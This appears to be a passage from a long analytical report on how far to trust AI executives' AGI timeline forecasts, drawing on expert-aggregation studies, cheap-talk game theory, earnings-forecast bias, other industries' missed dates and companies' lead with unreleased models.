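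Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same seed questions both set the weights and tested them, but that test is too easy. The best test would use the real target questions, whose answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The performance-weighted forecast typically scored 1.4 times as high as the equal-weighted one, down from 3.4 times in the easier test.

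The gain from performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecast was about twice as informative as the simple average but somewhat less well calibrated. A forecaster who worries mainly about overconfidence, as one might with AI timelines, could reasonably prefer the simple average. The gain was also larger in studies whose best expert was well calibrated (a factor of 1.54, against 1.14 in the others). In one study, San Diego, equal weights did better no matter what share of the questions was used to set the performance weights.

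Other researchers had found weaker results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he analyzed, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

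Cooke's answer is that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible, so the forecast for heads rises to

(4/5 × 80%) + (1/5 × 20%) = 68%.

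The test then scores this forecast on the missing tail, to which the forecast gives a probability of only 32%. Removing any question raises the weight of whoever was wrong about it.

The bias is real, and holding back 20% of the questions probably leaves a milder form of it, so 26 out of 33 may be an underestimate. But Cooke was defending his own method, and he and Colson judged it by the same scores that it uses to set weights. Eggstaff and colleagues instead compared medians on the older studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions weren't independent, because they came from reshuffling the seed questions of just 62 studies.

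### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament on politics, economics and security. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions that stayed open for weeks or months, and could revise their forecasts at any time.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 of these volunteers and 261 events. Researchers randomly assigned people to bet in prediction markets or to state probabilities in polls. Market prices beat the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past scores, and recalibrated the result. Recalibrating usually means pushing an average away from 50%, because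 averages tend to be too cautious when each person has only some of the evidence. One common formula is pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which turns 70% into 84% when a = 2.

Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* reports that the weights also reflected how forecasters behaved. A forum post, *Research summary prediction polling*, reports that the project's algorithm improved on an unweighted average by 35%. Since the algorithm combined several adjustments, weighting by past accuracy probably accounts for only part of that improvement.

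The project had far more data on each person than anyone has on an executive. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes an analysis of 515 of the project's forecasters, who had answered an average of 43 questions each (median 32). When researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other.

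Skill was less stable from one season to the next, which is the more relevant comparison for someone using old claims to judge new ones. People's rankings in successive seasons correlated at 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* also found that they stayed highly accurate two years running, whereas lucky winners would be expected to slip back towards the average. However, the project had put them in elite teams, which may have helped.

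### When records are short

A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how reliable a shorter record would be. If r₁ is the reliability of a single question, the reliability of k questions is

rₖ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁).

Each half of the Good Judgment records had about 21.5 questions and a reliability of 0.75, so r₁ is about 0.12. This gives:

| Settled questions | Estimated reliability |
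|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.74 |

With a reliability of 0.30, someone who has done much worse than their peers on three questions should be expected to keep only about 30% of that gap in future, because the rest is probably luck. The share may be even smaller, since the correlations between seasons were much lower.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used IARPA's next tournament to test how quickly a forecaster's record becomes useful. Volunteers took tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge before making any forecasts. Once 20 questions had been settled, their records predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. But the records also covered how active people were, and until about 40 questions had been settled, the most useful part was the number of forecasts a person had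 made rather than their accuracy. Adding the records to the statistical model clearly improved it only at 60 questions.

The researchers then used the first 124 questions to set weights for 202 forecasters and tried the weights on 64 later questions. The unweighted average had a Brier score of 0.271. Weights based on past accuracy reduced it to between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on the measure of accuracy. Weights based only on the tests, education and other personal details did just as well, at 0.239. So most of the benefit came from telling stronger forecasters from weaker ones, which the researchers could do without a long record.

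Weighting forecasters by past accuracy sometimes doesn't improve the combined forecast. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared performance weights with equal weights for forecasts of an epidemic in the United States. For deaths, performance weights improved the combined forecast from computer models but not the one from human judgement. For cases, the two kinds of weight did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that simply taking the median in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's.

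A simple average is hard to beat when forecasters have short track records, because weights based on those records are mostly noise. A forecaster who was unlucky three times gets too little weight, and the combined forecast makes less use of what they know.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions

Several of the executives' open claims allow more time than the settled ones did, so it matters whether accuracy at one range predicts accuracy at another. The classic evidence is Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He measured calibration, which is whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He also measured discrimination, which is whether people give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlations he found:

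| Comparison | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term with long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Questions inside with questions outside a person's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |

On these figures, someone whose short-term calibration is one standard deviation better than average should be about half a standard deviation better than average on long-term questions. A short-term record is useful but far from decisive. Accuracy carried over less well between subjects than between time ranges, so Musk's many missed dates for rockets and cars should count less against his AI dates than missed AI dates would.

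Tetlock also found a correlation of 0.33 between overconfidence and fame, which he measured by things like media appearances and consulting work. Technology executives are much more famous than his experts were, so forecasters have a reason to widen the ranges around the executives' dates. The correlation doesn't show whether those dates are too early or too late.

The 2022 tournament offers a more direct test on AI, but only 38 of its 172 questions have been settled so far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on those 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

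The tournament can't yet show whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones, because nobody knows the long-range answers. Selecting the people with the best short-range scores would hardly have changed the group's view of long-run risk. The scores also mix AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology, so they are weak evidence of who understands AI. Hadshar similarly notes that superforecasters' reputation rests mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

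One of the remaining questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will be a better guide. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the AI experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did, an advantage of 3.2 bits. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have an advantage of only about 0.1 bits.

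### The mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala's much-cited comparison of AI timeline predictions does not show whether expertise matters, because the predictions had not been sorted by expertise. They attributed 62 of the 95 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and concluded that the two groups' dates were indistinguishable.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts used a column recording how each person had reached their date. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions had that label. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both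 the expert and non-expert groups. In the same piece, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
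| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do seem to differ, with AGI researchers the most optimistic, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, so that part of the original finding survives in a weaker form. The correction does not show that experts are more accurate, because none of the groups' dates for human-level AI could be compared with a known arrival date. Heads of AGI companies presumably belong with the AGI researchers, so a forecaster should expect early dates from them whatever their individual records.

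### Whether an executive's record is good enough

All the methods that use past accuracy need people to answer the same questions. Otherwise a poor forecaster looks the same as a good one who chose a hard question. The five AI claims with a usable stretch factor each came from a different speaker and concerned a different milestone. OpenAI's success with its research assistant and Musk's miss on AI smarter than any human are therefore almost no evidence of which of them forecasts better.

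The methods also need stated probabilities or ranges. Among the open claims, only Legg's has one, and nobody can score it until the end of 2027. The biggest gap is the small number of settled claims. Even Musk has only one settled claim about AI smarter than any human, while the tournament studies had dozens of results per person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same lack of settled forecasts across AGI forecasting.

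*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to assess forecasters without a record of their past accuracy. A language model checked more than 55,000 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 features, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The resulting score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did, but past accuracy was the better guide to a forecaster's overall skill. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

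The score's correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was 0.19, so it explains about 4% of the variation. An executive's published argument also differs from a volunteer's notes, because a company may have polished it for investors. Still, the correlation is a reason to prefer a date with an explanation to one without. Forecasters should be careful not to reward length, though. Human readers in the project gave longer explanations much higher marks, but length had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts.

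| Method | What it needs | What executives offer | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | About ten seed questions, with ranges | No answers to common seed questions | No |
| Good Judgment weighting | Dozens of common questions, with probabilities | A few settled claims on different milestones | No |
| Weights from tests | Scores for reasoning and thinking style | No scores | No |
| Scoring the explanation | One written explanation | Essays and interviews from some of them | As a weak check |
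| Equal weights | Forecasts of the same event | Dates for differently defined milestones | Yes, after fixing a definition |

Chief executives could fill the gap quickly by answering ten of the same questions that the LEAP panel already puts to technical staff at AI companies, with a range for each answer. The questions could cover rivals' benchmark scores, but not results that an executive has already seen inside the company, because the classical model assumes that experts don't know the answers.

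For now, equal weights are the only sound starting point. A forecaster should choose one definition of AGI, convert each person's claim into a probability of reaching it by a given date, and average the executive's probability with the others. Small errors in the weights don't change the average much. If an executive's claim implies a 60% chance of AGI by some date, and two outside forecasters say 30% and 20%, the simple average is 37%. Halving the executive's weight lowers it to 32%, and doubling it raises it to about 43%.

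## Incentives to announce early dates, and evidence from other industries

Executives gain when people believe AGI is close, so they may name early dates whatever they privately expect. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to discount an executive's date even if that executive has never missed one. Economists have worked out how much a listener can still learn from a speaker with this kind of incentive.

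### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then acts in a way that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when a false one is as easy to send as a true one.

Suppose an executive knows how many years away a milestone is, while the listener considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate but knows the executive wants that estimate to be half a year too early. The executive then can't credibly give an exact date. If the listener took "six years" at face value, an executive who knew the milestone was six and a half years away would say "six years." If the listener added half a year to correct for that, the executive would subtract another half, and so on.

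Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the executive says only "soon", "later" or "much later", and the listener takes these to mean 0 to 5.3 years, 5.3 to 8.7 and 8.7 to 10. The listener's best estimates are then the midpoints of 2.7, 7 and 9.3 years. An executive who knows that the milestone is six years away would like the listener to estimate 5.5. Saying "later" produces an estimate 1.5 years above that, and saying "soon" produces one 2.8 years below it, so the executive does better by truthfully saying "later".

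The boundaries have to fall where the executive is indifferent between two messages. If the executive wants an estimate b years too early, this makes each range 4b years wider than the next later one. The ranges must also fit into ten years, so there can be N of them only if

2N(N − 1)b < 10.

The table shows the most informative outcome for several biases. The error is the root-mean-square error of the listener's estimate.

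| Bias (b) | Ranges the listener can tell apart | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 0–5.3, 5.3–8.7 and 8.7–10 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 0–7 and 7–10 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 0–9 and 9–10 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 years or more | None | 2.9 years |

So forecasters learn nothing from a speaker with a bias of two and a half years. The widest range is always at the early end, so a late date is more precise than "soon". In October 2026, a month after Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI, Hassabis thought it was still two to three years off. His view is more informative than another "next year" would have been, but it is still weak evidence, because he also gains if people don't credit a rival with AGI.

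Sobel (2007), in lecture notes titled *Cheap Talk*, adds that listeners can learn from a speaker's claims only if what the speaker wants them to believe depends on the truth. An executive who always wants people to expect AGI as early as possible will say the same thing whatever the truth is, so listeners will learn nothing. Musk's repeated "end of next year" looks rather like this. Sobel also shows that the results change when speakers can prove things. If executives could prove that a milestone was at least as close as they claimed, those with the best evidence would show it, and listeners would draw conclusions about those who didn't. But AI companies also have other reasons to keep results private, such as preventing rivals from learning about them.

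The basic model assumes a listener who understands the speaker's incentives and adjusts for them. *Naive Audience and Communication Bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) points out that such a listener can't be deceived, and studies what happens when part of the audience is naive. A partly naive audience seems closer to the one for AI timelines, since many people read the date in a headline and know little about the speaker's finances.

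A listener may also know that a speaker is biased but not by how much. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) summarises a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors who know a manager's incentives can correct the forecast exactly, while investors who are unsure of the incentives react less to it. Forecasters face the same choice between moving an executive's date later and giving it less weight.

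### When reputation keeps a speaker honest

Speakers who will need to be believed again have a reason to be accurate. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. A speaker becomes credible by being reliably accurate, and even a self-interested speaker may find this worthwhile. But at some point the speaker can benefit by misleading a listener who has come to trust them.

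*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models a similar speaker who makes repeated announcements. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker follows a fixed, fairly honest policy or is an opportunist imitating someone who does. When the speaker's reputation is very high, the opportunist always lies and the listener still believes the message.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a strong reputation can survive false announcements. Suppose that when a milestone is not near, the fairly honest type still announces "soon" 20% of the time and the opportunist always does. A listener who was initially 99% sure the speaker was the fairly honest type would still be 95% sure after one false "soon" and 80% sure after two. A listener who was initially 60% sure would be only 23% sure after the first.

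In Mathevet and colleagues' model, everyone learns the truth after each announcement. With AGI dates, that can take years. Rogers and Stocken describe a related result from Stocken's earlier work, that managers almost always report truthfully if they are patient, investors judge them over a long enough period, and a later earnings report is good enough to check them against. AGI has no equivalent of the earnings report. When a date passes, an executive can say that the milestone arrived under another definition, or that the prediction holds "on many teams", as Amodei did about code. Reputation should therefore restrain claims about a named product or benchmark far more than claims about AGI.

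### What executives gain and lose from early dates

The most obvious incentive to announce early dates is money. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard the executives' AGI dates as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) explained that the cost of the race was pushing even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI towards going public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026.

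Early dates probably help with recruitment too, since a researcher who expects AGI within two years has a reason to move now to a company that might build it. They also give executives influence over policy, because officials who expect AGI soon will want to hear from the people making it. A forum post, *AGI Hype*, goes further and argues that the industry's talk of existential danger draws policymakers' attention away from copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. That may happen, but a government that believes a dangerous technology is two years away could also decide to restrict it.

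Legal liability discourages early dates, at least in formal documents. American law protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts made in good faith, but Rogers and Stocken note that companies lose this protection if a plaintiff proves that a manager knew a forecast was false. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. An executive preparing an offering has to be more careful in the prospectus, which describes the company to investors, than on a podcast.

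Anthropic's prospectus shows some of this caution. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Amodei's reputation and a dispute with the Pentagon (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. The prospectus is extreme for a share offering but mild compared with what Amodei says elsewhere, so both descriptions can be right.

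Ortutay also reports that in September 2026, about a month before the filing, Amodei warned that in six to 12 months an AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. This new timeline claim has a window from March to September 2027. A forecaster can't work out his motive from the warning alone. It gives governments a reason to intervene, which Anthropic itself lists as a risk, but investors could also take it as a sign that the technology is about to become enormously powerful.

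Spending is better evidence of what executives believe than their statements are, because their companies lose money if they misjudge it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is about six times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so Anthropic could end up paying for machines it doesn't need. Anthropic also admits that it underestimated its computing needs in the past, a rare documented case of an AI company expecting too little. The commitments show that its leaders expect demand to grow quickly, but demand could grow quickly for years without AGI.

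On balance, the incentives favour early dates in interviews and more careful ones in legal documents. Forecasters should give more weight to a company's filings than to what its chief executive says on stage, and should take notice if the two differ.

### Whether the executives believed it before they had companies

Some of these people expected an early arrival of AGI before they had anything to sell. By 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg was predicting on his personal blog that human-level AI would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. In November 2026 he gave somewhat better than even odds that it would arrive before 2028, which is much the same forecast. Altman was writing about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, though he did not commit to a date.

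Musk's history is less reassuring because he brought his date forward to the end of 2025 only after founding xAI in 2023. But ChatGPT had also appeared by then, and many people with no AI company shortened their timelines too.

An early and sincere belief is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it doesn't remove the bias, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AGI companies than people who expect it in 2080. Sincerity does change how a forecaster should correct for that bias. A sincere optimist reports everything they know, so a forecaster who can estimate how optimistic they are can adjust the date and keep the rest of the information. If a speaker shades dates on purpose, the forecaster can recover only a rough version of what the speaker knows.

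Legg's consistency also limits how much anyone can learn from his current forecast. He reached it long before today's models existed, so it can't have been based on them. Results inside DeepMind may have kept him from changing it, but he gave outsiders largely the same forecast 17 years ago.

### Managers' earnings forecasts

Company managers have similar incentives when they forecast their own profits, and the actual profits are later published. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share, which 600 American companies issued between 1996 and 2000, on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. They defined the error as the forecast minus the actual earnings, divided by the share price.

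They expected managers to exaggerate more when they had a reason to and when investors would find it hard to notice. To measure how hard that was, they combined five signs that a company's earnings were difficult to predict, such as disagreement among outside analysts and wide ranges in managers' own forecasts. Managers of companies close to bankruptcy had a reason to sound optimistic, since they might otherwise lose their jobs. In industries dominated by a few firms, managers had a reason to sound gloomy, because high expected profits attract competitors.

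Both predictions held. As biased forecasts became harder to detect, distressed companies' forecasts became more optimistic relative to those of healthy companies (a t-statistic of 8.98, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance), and forecasts from companies in concentrated industries became more pessimistic (a t-statistic of −3.30). Forecasts made further ahead were also more optimistic. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that managers who are more likely to be exposed are less likely to manipulate their forecasts.

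Rogers and Stocken found that a manager's previous forecast error did not significantly predict the next one (1.49). This suggests that a speaker's situation can be a better guide than their last result, including when forecasters weigh the misses of 2025 and 2026. The test was weak, however, because 349 of the 955 forecasts had no earlier error and Rogers and Stocken entered zero for them. The result was still insignificant when they left those companies out.

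Managers' forecasts were too high on average by 1.5% of the share price when they were more optimistic than analysts' forecasts, and by 1.8% when they were less optimistic. For a company that earns 5% of its share price in a year, either error is about a third of annual profit. Investors were sceptical of the more optimistic forecasts at once but initially took the less optimistic ones at face value. Blanes i Vidal (2003) found the same asymmetry in how investors respond to securities analysts, and showed that it makes sense if listeners suspect a bias towards optimism. But in Rogers and Stocken's data, the forecasts below analysts' were just as biased upwards as those above, and share prices took up to 30 more trading days to reflect that. When an AI executive postpones a date, a forecaster should likewise not assume that the new date is unbiased.

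AI companies meet several of the conditions associated with optimistic forecasts. Their claims often look years ahead instead of six months, nobody audits the result, and most of them need outside money. IESE Insight describes a study of venture-funded start-ups, whose longer-range forecasts were biased upwards because the firms needed further rounds of finance. The bias was more common in firms whose value lay in hard-to-price assets such as patents and cutting-edge expertise. However, Rogers and Stocken left out the incentive to raise money because an earlier study had found that companies raising capital made unbiased forecasts when the threat of lawsuits was severe, which is another reason to trust claims in a prospectus more than claims on a podcast.

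The size of the bias doesn't carry over to AI timelines, since an error in earnings per share can't be converted into years. The effect of industry concentration may not carry over either. The few companies that dominate advanced AI might want to discourage newcomers, but announcing that AGI is far away would also discourage their own investors.

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compares earnings forecasts by managers and outside analysts. Managers were more accurate when results depended on decisions that outsiders could hardly anticipate, for example when a company had excess capacity or unusually large inventories. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes followed macroeconomic factors such as GDP or energy costs. The two were about equally accurate on matters affecting a whole industry.

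The AI record partly fits this. OpenAI met its own goal of an automated research intern, which depended on what one company did. Altman admitted that he had been wrong about the economy, while LEAP's forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AGI would count as an industry matter, on which Hutton and colleagues would give neither side an advantage. But so few companies are at the front of AI that one company's unreleased model can be the most advanced in the industry. Insiders may therefore know more about AGI than ordinary managers know about their industries.

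### Driverless cars and cultured meat

Developers of driverless cars and cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) also needed years of investment before they had much to sell. The table lists some of their best-known dates.

| Claim | Time allowed | What happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | 5 years | Waymo, which began at Google, opened driverless taxis to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
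| Ford, August 2016: driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | About 5 years | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Never arrived |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | 25 months | Its subsidiary Cruise opened rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022; General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 | 2.0 |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 20 months | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car | At least 3.6 |
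| Memphis Meats, February 2016: cultured meat on sale within five years | 5 years | American regulators approved its chicken in June 2023 | 1.5 |
| Hampton Creek, June 2017: cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018 | 18 months | Singapore approved its chicken in December 2020 | 2.3 |

The median is a little over 2, compared with 1.2 for the five AI claims. These are famous examples and not a fair sample, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also makes the companies look more accurate than they were, because the factors for cultured meat count the first approval as the product's arrival, although years later few people had ever been able to buy the meat.

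In both driverless cars and cultured meat, an impressive demonstration came years before a product. Google put a blind man alone in a driverless car on public roads in Austin in 2015, five years before Waymo's service opened to the public. Mark Post served a cultured beef burger in London in 2013, seven years before anyone could buy cultured meat. This pattern should carry over to AI wherever a claim requires a system to work reliably without supervision. In 2025, AI agents could write good code but still got stuck on a drop-down menu. The pattern is also relevant to Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, which would have to be built and made safe around people.

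Other obstacles apply much less to AI. A driverless car that makes one serious mistake in a thousand trips is unusable, but a programmer can use a model that is wrong one time in ten if the errors are easy to catch. Cultured-meat companies have to pay to feed and grow every batch of cells, while an AI company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Regulators also had to approve the cars and the cultured meat before companies could sell them, but they have seldom had to approve a new language model.

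AI differs most from driverless cars and cultured meat in how well outsiders forecast it. Neither of those products arrived sooner than most outside forecasters expected, so a sceptic who ignored the companies would have done well. In AI, the same sceptic would have been badly wrong about FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem. Discounting an executive's date means moving towards another forecast, which improves accuracy only if that forecast is better. A forecaster who discounted Hassabis's Navier–Stokes claim because of the record on driverless cars, and used the LEAP panel's 10% instead, would have made a larger error than one who added a few months to his date.

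Executives can also be wrong about when a technology will arrive but right that it will, as Brin was about driverless taxis. Defenders of the cultured-meat companies can likewise argue that progress is real but slow, and that founders have to generate optimism to fund it. That need for funding would explain why their dates are early, but it wouldn't make the dates more useful.

### The uplifts that planners use

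Planners of public projects have long assumed that first estimates are too optimistic, and they correct for it before anything has gone wrong. The British Treasury's guidance on optimism bias draws on a 2002 review by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald of 50 large public projects. It gives an upper limit for the percentage that planners should add to the duration of each type of project:

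- Standard buildings: 4%
- Standard civil engineering: 20%
- Non-standard civil engineering: 25%
- Non-standard buildings: 39%
- Equipment and development projects, including software: 54%

Planners start with the upper limit and reduce it as they show that they have dealt with particular risks. For equipment and development, the upper limit is 54% and the lower limit is 10%. These are stretch factors of 1.54 and 1.1, so a three-year claim would become about 3.3 to 4.6 years. Of the five AI claims with a usable stretch factor, three are compatible with an uplift of 54% or less, and Musk's would be a fourth only if his milestone arrived almost immediately.

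Planners can also choose how much to add to an estimate according to how much risk they will accept. Guidance that Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote for Britain's transport department in 2004 recommends adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. A forecaster could likewise keep two dates for a milestone, a middle estimate and a later one by which it should very probably have arrived.

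The principle of an uplift applies to AI timelines better than the Treasury's percentages do. An uplift is based on how similar projects turned out, so forecasters don't need a long record for each executive. But the projects behind the Treasury's figures had a specification, a budget and a known way of doing the work, whereas nobody has built AGI and the companies don't agree on what it is. The figures also come from finished projects, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how often a goal like Ford's is abandoned.

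## What access to unreleased models tells executives

Executives gain from predicting early dates, but they also have access to models that outsiders can't use. How much this access improves their forecasts depends on how long companies keep a new ability to themselves, and outsiders can now work out how long that was for several models.

### How far ahead of the public the companies have been

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce or release it until March 2023. The forecasting tournament on threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022, so during the tournament's last few months OpenAI had a model the forecasters knew nothing about. That may explain some of their errors on MMLU and the other academic tests.

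OpenAI hid much less in 2025. On 19 July it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's Mathematical Olympiad problems, days after the contestants sat the exam. In late August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the public would not get this model for months. By the end of November anyone could download the Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached the same standard on the same problems. The public had no access to this ability for about four months, but outsiders knew of it almost from the start.

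Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published on 7 April. The company withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received the preview. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model". Outsiders did not know about the preview for the first six weeks of that period.

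Fable 5 did not close the gap in cybersecurity. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but it passes questions about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic was still launching the two versions side by side in November, according to its *Announcements*.

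The internal models behind OpenAI's mathematics are harder to date. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026) reports that on 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof eight days later, on 26 October, but that delay doesn't indicate how long outsiders must wait for the models themselves.

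| Model | Inside the company by | Announced | Ability open to the public | Months until the news | Months until public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 | About 7 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | November 2025, from a rival | Almost 0 | About 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
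| OpenAI's models behind the local smoothing proof | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Unknown | 0.3 | Unknown |

The list can include only abilities that a company eventually revealed, so it may make the gaps look too short. AI Frontiers argues that companies increasingly keep systems well ahead of the public's. But if one company were years ahead, its releases should have been far better than its rivals', and they haven't been. Patel observed in a February 2026 interview with Amodei that the leading companies just change places every few months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

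The companies also seem close to each other. CA23 (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's lead will probably end up at less than a month. If so, the heads of several companies are looking at similar unreleased models, and their forecasts contain much less independent evidence than we would expect from the number of executives making them.

### How much a few months' lead helps

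An executive who sees models three and a half months before release effectively has that much of a head start on everyone else when forecasting. This helps a lot with a forecast for next summer but hardly at all with one for 2029.

A simple model gives a rough size for the advantage. Suppose surprises in AI progress build up evenly over time, so that the variance of a forecast is proportional to how far ahead it looks. An executive with a lead of L months, forecasting H months ahead, then has a typical error of

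√(1 − L ÷ H)

times an outsider's. The table shows how much smaller the executive's error would be for forecasts made in December 2026, using the gaps for Mythos Preview and GPT-4.

| Forecast for | With a 3.5-month lead | With a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 35% smaller | No error left |
| December 2027 | 16% | 35% |
| December 2028 | 8% | 16% |
| December 2029 | 5% | 10% |

These figures overstate the executive's advantage, because they are calculated as if outsiders knew nothing about a model until they could use it. Anthropic published a system card with pages of test scores for Mythos Preview in April, and METR soon measured the model's time horizon. If the executive's lead is only the six weeks before the April announcement, the advantage for a one-year forecast falls to about 6%.

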